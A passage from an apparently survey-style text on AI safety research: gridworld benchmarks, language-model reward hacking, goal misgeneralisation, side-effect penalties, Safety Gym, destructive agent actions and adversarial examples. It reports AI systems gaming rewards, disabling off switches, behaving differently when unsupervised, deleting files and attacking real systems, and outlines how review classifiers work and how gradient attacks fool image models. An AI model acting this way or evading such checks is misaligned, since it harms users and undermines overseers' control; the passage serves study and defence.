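A stronger reply is that writing a problem as a program makes it precise. The sentence "The agent should not mind interruption" leaves open how to score an interrupted episode, which a programmer has to decide. Rainbow's safe behaviour depended on which of two moves the software recorded, a detail that is easy to miss when discussing the problem in words. But theoretical work published the year before had predicted that algorithms of Rainbow's type would be indifferent to interruption, so this result was not very surprising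 either.

Leike and colleagues wrote that tests of this kind can show that an agent has a problem but not that it has none, and they did not claim that the suite could certify an agent as safe. They also anticipated the objection that it is unfair to judge an agent by a score it cannot see. They answered that designers will often give real systems a faulty reward and will want them to follow the intent behind it. Training an agent on the hidden score would not count as a solution. They wanted methods that work across many puzzles, such as a general preference for reversible actions, or asking people for advice.

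### What became of the suite

DeepMind's public code repository, *AI safety gridworlds*, gained one more puzzle after the paper and attracted a moderate following. When it was about eight years old, 612 users had bookmarked it and 125 had copied it to develop further. By then DeepMind had not changed the code for almost four years and had archived it.

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2025) extended the code to several agents and several objectives at once, because they considered the original arguably oversimplified. In one of their puzzles the agent needs food but loses points for eating too much, so an agent that maximises eating fails. In another, food grows back only if the agent leaves some behind. The original maps had a fixed layout, which an agent could memorise, so Pihlakas and Pyykkö randomised theirs and tested agents on layouts not used in training.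 Researchers working on side effects moved to larger worlds such as SafeLife.

### Language models in the grids

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) used the original puzzles to test four language models, presenting each grid as text with a letter or symbol for every object. The prompt identified the model as the letter A, listed the four possible moves and included the model's last few steps. The researchers left out any mention of a goal, a reward or a safety rule to keep the models from recognising the puzzles and imitating safe behaviour. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps, spread over five random seeds.

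The table gives average scores on three of the puzzles, with the visible reward first and the hidden score second.

| Model | Absent Supervisor | Off switch | Boat race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 / 0.41 | −46.55 / −45.92 | −18.98 / −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 / 13.39 | −33.36 / −17.77 | 9.43 / 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 / 5.39 | −8.92 / 30.41 | −19.94 / −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 / 12.30 | −1.64 / 41.27 | 24.07 / 48.42 |

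Çağatan and Zhao concluded that reward hacking appears without any training on the task. Their main evidence is Absent Supervisor, where GPT-5-mini's visible reward was 28.09 and its hidden score only 13.39. But any model that always crosses the yellow tile would show a gap of about this size. It avoids the visible 30-point penalty in the half of episodes without a supervisor, so its two scores differ by 15 points on average. The four reported gaps are close to this, ranging from 13.5 to 17.1. The researchers also report that the models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. The models had no way of knowing that the tile was off limits, and nothing in these results suggests that they behaved differently when unwatched.

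In the off-switch puzzle, by contrast, the score alone would have made one model look safe. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a nearly perfect hidden score of 41.27, as a model indifferent to shutdown would. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile, marked I, for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, and when it could no longer move, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

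Çağatan and Zhao tested whether leaving the goal out of the prompt explained the poor results, though only with one model on one puzzle. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had scored 48.42 without that instruction. They inferred that the prompt was not the main problem, because a capable model can work out the task from the layout.

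The results support a weaker conclusion. Stating the goal closed more than half the gap between the two models, but nobody tried this on the other models. Qwen3-235B-Instruct also wasn't exploiting the reward to begin with, since its visible reward was −19.94. None of the four models had a higher visible score than hidden score in this puzzle. In one recorded episode, GPT-5-mini kept moving back and forth between two cells even after noting that it was doing so, but it couldn't see any reward and may simply have been lost.

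### Training the models on the visible reward

The second half of the study is better evidence of reward hacking because the models did learn from the visible reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, on four of the puzzles. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model makes several attempts from the same starting point and learns to favour those that beat the group's average. Before training, all four models scored close to the minimum.

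In the boat race, models of every size learned to move back and forth over one arrow tile. The two larger ones ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. In Absent Supervisor, two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, the gap expected from always crossing the punishment tile.

The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, averaged a visible score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. A model that always crossed the tile would average a visible score below 35 because of the supervisor's penalties, so this one had probably learned to avoid the tile when the supervisor was present and to cross it otherwise. If so, it is the only case in the study that reproduces the original worry about supervision. The researchers ran out of computing budget before its training had settled.

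Çağatan and Zhao describe these results as failures of exploration, in which a competent model settles on the first strategy that earns reward and never discovers the safe one. They tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their own history, and rewarding varied output. None of these helped. But better exploration could hardly have fixed either puzzle, because an agent that explored everything and then maximised its reward would still have no reason to behave safely. Laps earn no more visible reward than shuttling, and the long way round earns less than the short cut when the supervisor is away.

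The explanation fits a third puzzle better. In this one, the agent must cross an island without touching water, and the two scores agree. The three smaller models learned to walk into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal, since both end the episode. Drowning quickly also lost fewer points than wandering until time ran out. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the real goal. On the fourth puzzle, which has moving lava, training worked well at every model size.

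### CoinRun

The specification puzzles all have a faulty reward. Soares and Fallenstein's smiling dolls illustrate how a system can fail without one when its training examples fit two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in deep reinforcement learning. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though its reward in training was correct.

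Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left of each level, avoids monsters and pits, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. The researchers trained an agent on many such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

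During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always led to the same place, so both earned the same reward. The agent had apparently learned the simpler rule, "go right". When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin.

The researchers also investigated which wrong goal the agent had learned. The training algorithm has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Although the reward was for reaching the coin, the critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there, but all 114 times it reached the wall, the actor carried on through it, simply moving right.

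Similar things happened in other games. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained where there were many chests and few keys, collected every key it could find even when it had far more keys than chests to open.

To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test. Let τ be the path an agent takes. One formula, p_agt(τ), gives the probability of that path for an agent pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals. Another, p_dev(τ), gives its probability for a program with no goal, averaged over such programs. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new situation and, on average,

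p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability that an agent walking to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 7% for an agent that had become stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

An agent can easily hit the coin by accident, so the size of the effect is harder to judge. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found in *CoinRun* that a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it had been moved, while a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at staying alive. The trained agent sometimes jumped against the final wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it, which is better evidence than the percentages that it was not looking for coins. The researchers' own method, which generated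 two guesses about the goal and let a person choose between them, raised the figure to 71.70%. The algorithm is proprietary, and two of the five researchers worked for a company, Aligned AI.

### From the coin to language models

This result applies beyond video games, because even a perfectly accurate reward cannot determine which goal a model learns when two goals fit the training data equally well. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the definition from reinforcement learning to any learning system. They also required that the model be able to do the intended task in the new situation, so that failures caused by a lack of ability would not count.

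One of their examples used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Its prompt contained ten worked dialogues in which the computer asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then did a sum. When Gopher got a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but the dialogues in its prompt were consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first".

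A more worrying example was InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting. Perhaps its training had consisted mostly of harmless questions, for which an informative answer is also harmless. However, the labellers had put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues left open which explanation was right. They also pointed out that deliberately constructed examples give little evidence of how likely the problem is in practice.

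Later researchers copied the design of the CoinRun experiment, in which two goals call for the same behavior during training but different behavior in testing. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice mathematics problems where the right answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the problems right, compared with 82% for a copy trained on shuffled options. Some larger Qwen2.5 models still solved the problems after the options were shuffled.

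As in CoinRun, different parts of the behaviour could follow different rules. Qwen2.5-3B often worked out the right number but chose the wrong option. This happened on 19% of problems according to a simple check of the final number, and on 66% according to an AI judge. Further training on shuffled options fixed some models but left others with a strong preference for option A.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a more extreme case. They taught a small model to answer questions as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. When they then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Training had selected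 Alice without removing any of the model's knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that the set-up is artificial. They built it to study the risk that a model able to tell training from real use could pass every test without becoming any more reliable afterwards.

Researchers also connect CoinRun with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as giving harmful advice, makes it misbehave broadly. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as a more recent form of unintended generalisation. The o3 experiments on reward-seeking used similar reasoning, putting what the grader rewards in conflict with what users want, although the two normally agree.

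The obvious remedy is more varied training. It worked in CoinRun, where the researchers knew to vary the coin's position. For a language model, nobody can list everything that stayed constant during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to address this problem by training agents to minimise their worst shortfall from the best possible result, rather than maximise their average reward. This gives more weight to rare situations in which two goals call for different behaviour. The early results were promising, but the method did not prevent the failure in every case.

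### The grids and CoinRun on the four questions

The gridworlds left out people. A formula represented what the designers wanted, and the agents could not ask what that was or form any idea of who was supervising them. CoinRun left out less, because the problem it illustrates is an ambiguity in the training data, and the game contains that ambiguity. But the agent did not know it was in training and had no reason to hide its goal. Langosco and colleagues did not claim to have shown that the agent represented a goal internally.

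Language models had general knowledge that the earlier agents lacked, but their results on the grids depended heavily on what the prompt told them and how they read the symbols. Training on a faulty reward still produced the same cheating in 2026 as in 2017. The pattern seen in CoinRun carried over better. It appeared in several kinds of language models, though mostly in experiments designed to produce it, and no one knows how often it arises by itself.

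Neither the grid puzzles nor CoinRun has produced a dependable method for making a deployed system safe. The grids have served mainly as clear illustrations and as a basis for other benchmarks. CoinRun gave researchers a way to design experiments and a distinction between failures of ability and failures of goal, and they now apply both to language models.

Without a safety motive, researchers would still have studied moving lava and misleading correlations, because these make products unreliable, but they would have had little reason to give an agent an off switch and see whether it pressed the button. CoinRun came from ordinary research on generalisation, but the idea of testing an agent's goal separately from its skill came from discussions about the safety of advanced AI that had begun by 2016.

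## Side effects and safe exploration recast as penalties and limits

In settings larger than a small gridworld, an instruction specifies a task and almost nothing else. The original worry about side effects is that a capable agent will damage whatever the instruction omits. For example, if breaking a vase doesn't lower its reward, the agent will break one to save a step.

Designers could add a penalty for each kind of damage, but nobody can list every kind. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a similar difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. A program that reasons about an action needs a description of everything the action leaves unchanged, and there are too many such things to list.

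### One penalty for all disturbances

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaced the list with a single term, which they subtracted from the reward:

total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, and s′ is a comparison state, such as the world before the agent arrived. The function d measures how far apart s and s′ are, and β is a weight the designer chooses.

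Suppose a short route is worth 10 but breaks a vase, which counts as a disturbance of 4, while a longer route is worth 8 and disturbs nothing. With a penalty weight of β, the short route scores 10 − 4β, so the agent switches to the longer one when 10 − 4β < 8, or β > 0.5. Suppose the same agent can earn 100 by making an omelette, and breaking the eggs also counts as 4. It will make the omelette at any weight below 25. Weights between 0.5 and 25 therefore save the vase and still produce the omelette, whereas a strict ban on irreversible actions would forbid breaking either the vase or the eggs.

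The penalty treats change as bad in general. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) traced this to an assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. That assumption is plausible for a living room but much less so for a hospital ward.

### What to compare the world with

The obvious comparison state is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid representing a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish was moving towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish would have been irreversible and incurred a penalty, so the agent took it off the belt, preventing a change that the customer wanted.

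Another choice of comparison world is the one that would exist if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But in a second grid, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so rescuing it counts as a departure. The agent therefore collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

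In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each change then counts once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. This version can miss delayed effects. For example, a vase that the agent puts on a conveyor belt is still intact a moment later and breaks only when it falls off the end. To catch such effects, the software has to simulate both worlds forward with the agent idle and compare the results.

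### Relative reachability

The designer also has to choose the measure d. One candidate is how hard it would be to return to the comparison state. However, the penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead counted how many possible states the agent had put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

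The sum runs over all states x in the set S. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In a world without chance, it is zero if the agent can never reach x. Otherwise it is γᴺ, where N is the smallest number of steps needed and γ is a number just below 1. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. Because of the maximum with zero, the measure counts losses of reachability and ignores gains.

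For example, suppose γ is 1, so that each state is either reachable or not, and states differ only in which vases are broken. At the start, the agent can reach every combination of broken and intact vases. Breaking one vase rules out half of these combinations, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two rules out three quarters, and breaking k rules out a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The penalty rises with each vase broken, but the tenth adds less than 0.001, so an agent that has broken nine has little reason to spare the tenth.

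### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability gives every state equal importance. Turner and colleagues asked how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

new reward = R(s, a) − β · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could earn under goal i after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting slightly less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over the goals i. This method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP).

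The other goals can be random, because an action that hampers many random goals probably also hampers the one the designers failed to state. For example, a broken machine is no use for making any kind of widget. In one experiment, five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour.

Because of the absolute value bars in the formula, AUP penalises gains in ability as much as losses. An agent that is about to be switched off will soon be unable to pursue anything, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve. AUP penalises that increase, while a measure that counts only losses does not. The method therefore relates to the worry that capable systems will gather resources and resist shutdown, and Turner later included it in a thesis called *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

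### Results in small grids

Turner and colleagues tested agents on five puzzles. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. An agent using the full version of AUP avoided all three, and it also passed the two puzzles that tested for offsetting and for interfering with others. An agent using relative reachability, with its effects measured against a world in which it had never acted, disabled its off switch and put the vase it had rescued back in danger.

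The successful AUP agent had a perfect simulator of its grid. A version without one failed on the off switch because it could not foresee the delayed effect. When the penalty's weight, β, was above 1, the agent never finished. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every Qᵢ to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the reward for finishing was 1 − β.

In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents trained with either relative reachability or AUP solved the sushi, vase and crate puzzles when the comparison skipped only the latest action. But for each puzzle the researchers tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best hidden score. That score reflects everything the designers want, while the penalty is meant for cases where nobody can write all of that down. Turner and colleagues suggested avoiding this problem by starting with a high weight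 and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

### SafeLife

Relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a small grid. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, offered a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0*, which they built on the Game of Life. In that game, a dead cell on a grid comes to life if it has exactly three live neighbours, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three, so a small change can spread across the board.

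The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Green patterns lie in between and are worth no points, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs them. Wainwright and Eckersley insisted that nobody should train an agent on this score, because the purpose was to test whether the agent would avoid damage it hadn't been told about.

They first tried a crude penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On the task of removing red cells from a still board, a weight of 1.5 reduced disturbance of the green patterns from 27% of the possible maximum to 12%, but the agent's share of the available points fell from 76% to 49%. On boards with spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random, a weight of 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 9% to 91%, because the agents destroyed the spawners to keep the board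 as it had been. The agent in the sushi restaurant had made the same mistake. When the only task was to reach the exit, a weight of 0.1 reduced the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without protecting the green patterns at all.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) did better with AUP. SafeLife has billions of states, too many for an agent to learn how well it could pursue a large set of random goals, so they trained an autoencoder to compress the agent's view of the board into one number, which they used as the only extra goal. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained on the task reward alone.

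| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy boards | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells, easy boards | About equal | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

The last row is the most impressive, because agents with the crude penalty usually earned no reward on those boards. On some of the still boards, though, the crude penalty protected the green cells better than AUP did. The agents also trained on only eight boards at a time and were tested on the same ones. When Turner and colleagues increased the number of boards, side effects tended to rise, although AUP still caused fewer than the ordinary agent. In a second set of runs on the easy building task, with the same settings, side effects fell only to just over half.

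*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trained a separate safety agent on SafeLife's side-effect signal. This can teach caution that carries over between SafeLife tasks, but no such signal exists outside the game.

### Objections to the penalties

Both methods treat doing nothing as harmless, but a car on a motorway crashes if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues noted that an agent that compares its actions with doing nothing would also have no reason to avoid spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it if the agent had done nothing.

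Offsetting is sometimes desirable. Lindner and colleagues repeated an example in which an agent opens the door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Closing the door offsets an effect of the agent's own action. A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing at that step penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door and gives it no credit for closing the door.

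Their most serious objection concerns capable agents. In a chaotic world, even walking across a room eventually changes the weather. An agent that could predict such consequences would find every action enormously disruptive, so it would do nothing unless the designer set the penalty's weight very low, which would permit real damage. The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, and the original worry was about very capable agents. Avoiding it requires a measure that counts a hurricane as important but not a slightly different breeze. Designing that measure takes some of the knowledge of human values that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

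*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna and others, 2020) later proposed rewarding the agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still do tasks it might be given in the future. The method still needed a description of what would happen by default, to separate the agent's effects from everyone else's, and the paper left the choice of that description to future work.

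### Safe exploration as a limit on cost

Safe exploration concerns the mistakes an agent makes while learning, even with a sound objective. OpenAI's recasting keeps two separate numbers, a reward for the task and a cost for unsafe events. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the field adopt this as its standard form:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

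J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is a limit that a person chooses. The mathematics was already well developed, and engineers had long written safety requirements as limits, so researchers needed little motivation from worries about advanced AI to do this work.

Ray and colleagues preferred a limit to a fixed penalty because designers know how much harm they will accept but not which weight will produce it. A common method, named after the mathematician Lagrange, finds the weight during training by maximising

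J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

and raising λ whenever the cost is over the limit. Take the two routes again, with a cost of 4 for the vase and a limit of 1 per trip. If the agent takes the short route with probability p, its expected cost is 4p and its expected reward is 8 + 2p. The best policy within the limit has p = ¼ and earns 8.5. The corresponding λ is 0.5, the weight at which the two routes are equally good. The limit has chosen the weight, but the agent still breaks a vase on one trip in four, because the limit applies to the average. That might be acceptable for vases, but not for people.

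### Safety Gym

In November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, the benchmark that went with this proposal. Three simulated robots had to reach places, press buttons or push boxes in 18 cluttered environments. The software added a cost at each step in which a robot did something unsafe, such as touching a fragile object or entering a danger zone.

The table gives averages over all 18 environments, relative to an ordinary agent that ignored the costs. TRPO and PPO are standard training algorithms. Constrained Policy Optimization is designed to respect the limit at every update.

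| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with adjustable λ | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with adjustable λ | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The two methods with an adjustable λ almost met the limit by the end, but gave up at least two thirds of the reward. The last column, which matters most for safe exploration, shows that they still caused about a quarter of the ordinary agent's harm while learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a policy can break the limit while λ is still adjusting, so physical systems often need separate safeguards.

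Other groups built more environments, including some for driving and robot control, but *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) still found a shortage and added its own collection. The approach has since spread to robots controlled by large models that take in images and instructions. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains these robots in a learned simulation and scores reward and safety cost separately.

### Who supplies the cost

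Penalties and limits both assume that somebody can say what counts as unsafe. Some Safety Gym levels contain a vase that the robot can hit without penalty, so training there does not teach the robot to avoid it. The original problem remains unsolved for anything the cost function omits.

Ray and colleagues acknowledged the criticism that constraints are "simply moving the alignment problem around". They replied that people could teach a cost function by the same means as a reward function. They conjectured that the learned cost function might transfer better between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) follows their suggestion by learning the cost from human preferences. A cost learned this way depends on the quality of people's judgements, so it has the same weaknesses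 as preference learning in general.

Researchers have applied the same idea to text. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats each choice of word as a step in a constrained decision problem and learns the constraints from data. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model scores helpfulness, another scores harm, and training keeps the expected harm under a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the adjustable λ guarantees neither safety nor the best result, and returns to a fixed weight that applies only when expected harm exceeds the limit. Limiting harmful text is a different problem from preventing an agent from deleting the wrong folder.

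### Agents on real computers

Language-model agents now work on people's files, email and servers, and their side effects are easy to find. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as changing the wrong item or writing to the wrong person. Even among runs in which the agent did what the user asked, the figure was 12.8%. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this combination "harmful success" and tests for it in programming agents.

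*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), an article about file deletions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that OpenAI's own tests had found destructive actions in 0.019% of cases, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. The company described the model as "assuming that actions are allowed unless they are explicitly and unambiguously prohibited", which is almost the same as the original worry about side effects.

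Impact penalties were meant for agents that could not recognise damage, but a model that can recognise it may still go ahead. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that several models had broken into real systems during security exercises, after a misunderstanding left the test environment connected to the internet. When Anthropic later edited a record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

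*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents. It keeps the formula but replaces the values of random goals with scores from several weaker overseers. The system raises the penalty weight after a harmful action and lowers it after a safe one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. Somebody still has to recognise harm when it happens, and because the guarantee covers only how often harm happens, it would not prevent a one-off disaster.

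The companies' published accounts describe other methods. OpenAI noticed that its programming models were more likely to destroy data when they came across the user's edits. When training GPT-5.3-Codex, it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and it rewarded the model for leaving them alone. General penalties were meant to replace rewards like this one, which are written for a single known side effect. Vaughan also describes barriers outside the model, such as checks for dangerous commands and a sandbox that restricts which files the model can reach.

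Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve every command and file change. Some developers found this so tedious that they turned the checks off. In March 2026, the company introduced an alternative in which a second model reviews each action before it runs. According to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), this reviewer compares the action with what the user asked for and blocks anything that goes beyond the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that most individual and team subscribers now get auto mode automatically, and that it targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar classifier for the company's internal tests, which stops an attempted escape, ends the task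 and alerts a person.

Relative reachability also tried to measure irreversibility, by counting states and comparing imaginary worlds. The reviewer instead reads the command and judges it using what it learned from text about files, servers and people's wishes. This avoids the problem of chaotic effects, because a model can distinguish a deleted database, which matters, from a changed timestamp, which usually doesn't. But it also makes safety depend on correctly inferring what the user meant. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents took unauthorised actions in 38.8% of the tasks with ambiguous requests, compared with 8.4% of the others. A reviewer that reads the same ambiguous request may misinterpret it too.

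## Robustness recast as resistance to tiny changes in images

A model that reviews commands for danger will eventually receive commands unlike any in its training data. This may happen by chance, as when a speech recogniser trained in quiet rooms is used on a noisy street. An opponent may also choose an input because the model gets it wrong. The opponent can be another model, such as an agent trained against a reward model, which searches for whatever the reward model overrates.

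The original problem, building systems that do not fail badly in either case, is hard to turn into an experiment because nobody can list all the inputs a system might meet or supply the right answer for each. Researchers avoided both difficulties by starting from a labeled photograph and allowing only changes too small to alter what it shows. A good classifier should give the same answer for the changed photograph as for the original.

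*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two independent discoveries. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues, studying computer security, showed that an attacker could evade a classifier by slightly altering its input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Neither group's interest depended on concerns about advanced AI.

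The security researcher Nicholas Carlini gave a typical example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. A classifier was 88% confident that a photograph showed a tabby cat. After a change that people could barely see, it was 99% confident that the photograph showed guacamole. Carlini said this was not a real threat, because nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole, but that it pointed to a basic weakness in machine learning models.

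### The definition

Most of this research used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so to a classifier it is a list of 3,072 numbers. A classifier f is robust at an image x if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here δᵢ is the change to the i-th number and ε is the limit. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every permitted change.

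A person who labels one photograph has in effect labelled every image within the limit, so a program can score a classifier on an enormous number of new images without further human labelling. However, all of these images look like the ones the classifier was trained on. The definition leaves out unfamiliar objects, unusual weather, and opponents who make visible changes.

### Why tiny changes add up

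Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A photograph scores 0.6. An attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so all 1,000 together lower it by 1.0. The score falls to −0.4 and the answer changes, although each input moved by only 0.1.

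Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about √1000 × 0.001, or 0.03. This is why a classifier can handle ordinary noise well and still fail against an attacker. The gap widens with more inputs: with 100,000, the attacker could move the score by 100, while random shifts would move it by about 0.3.

A neural network isn't linear, but Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued in 2014 that it is close enough to linear over short distances for the same thing to happen. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of the weights, and an attacker can use it in a single step:

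x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

The sign function keeps only the direction in which each number should move, so every number moves by the full amount allowed.

This made the problem unusually convenient. As Carlini put it, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Ordinary software has no comparable method, so people have to find the faults in a compiled program one at a time.

### Adversarial training

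Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L(θ, x, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with label y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer part is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep this worst loss low. If the worst loss on an image is low enough, no permitted attack on it can succeed.

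Adversarial training solves the two parts in turn:

1. Take some training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Move every number a short step in the direction that increases the loss, and pull back any number that has gone past the limit. Repeat this several times. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8.
3. Adjust the network's weights by gradient descent to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
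4. Repeat with more images, attacking the network as it now stands.

Step 2 is called projected gradient descent (PGD), even though it increases the loss. Step 3 relies on Danskin's theorem. For a smooth function, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the worst point, so training on the attacked image moves the weights in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

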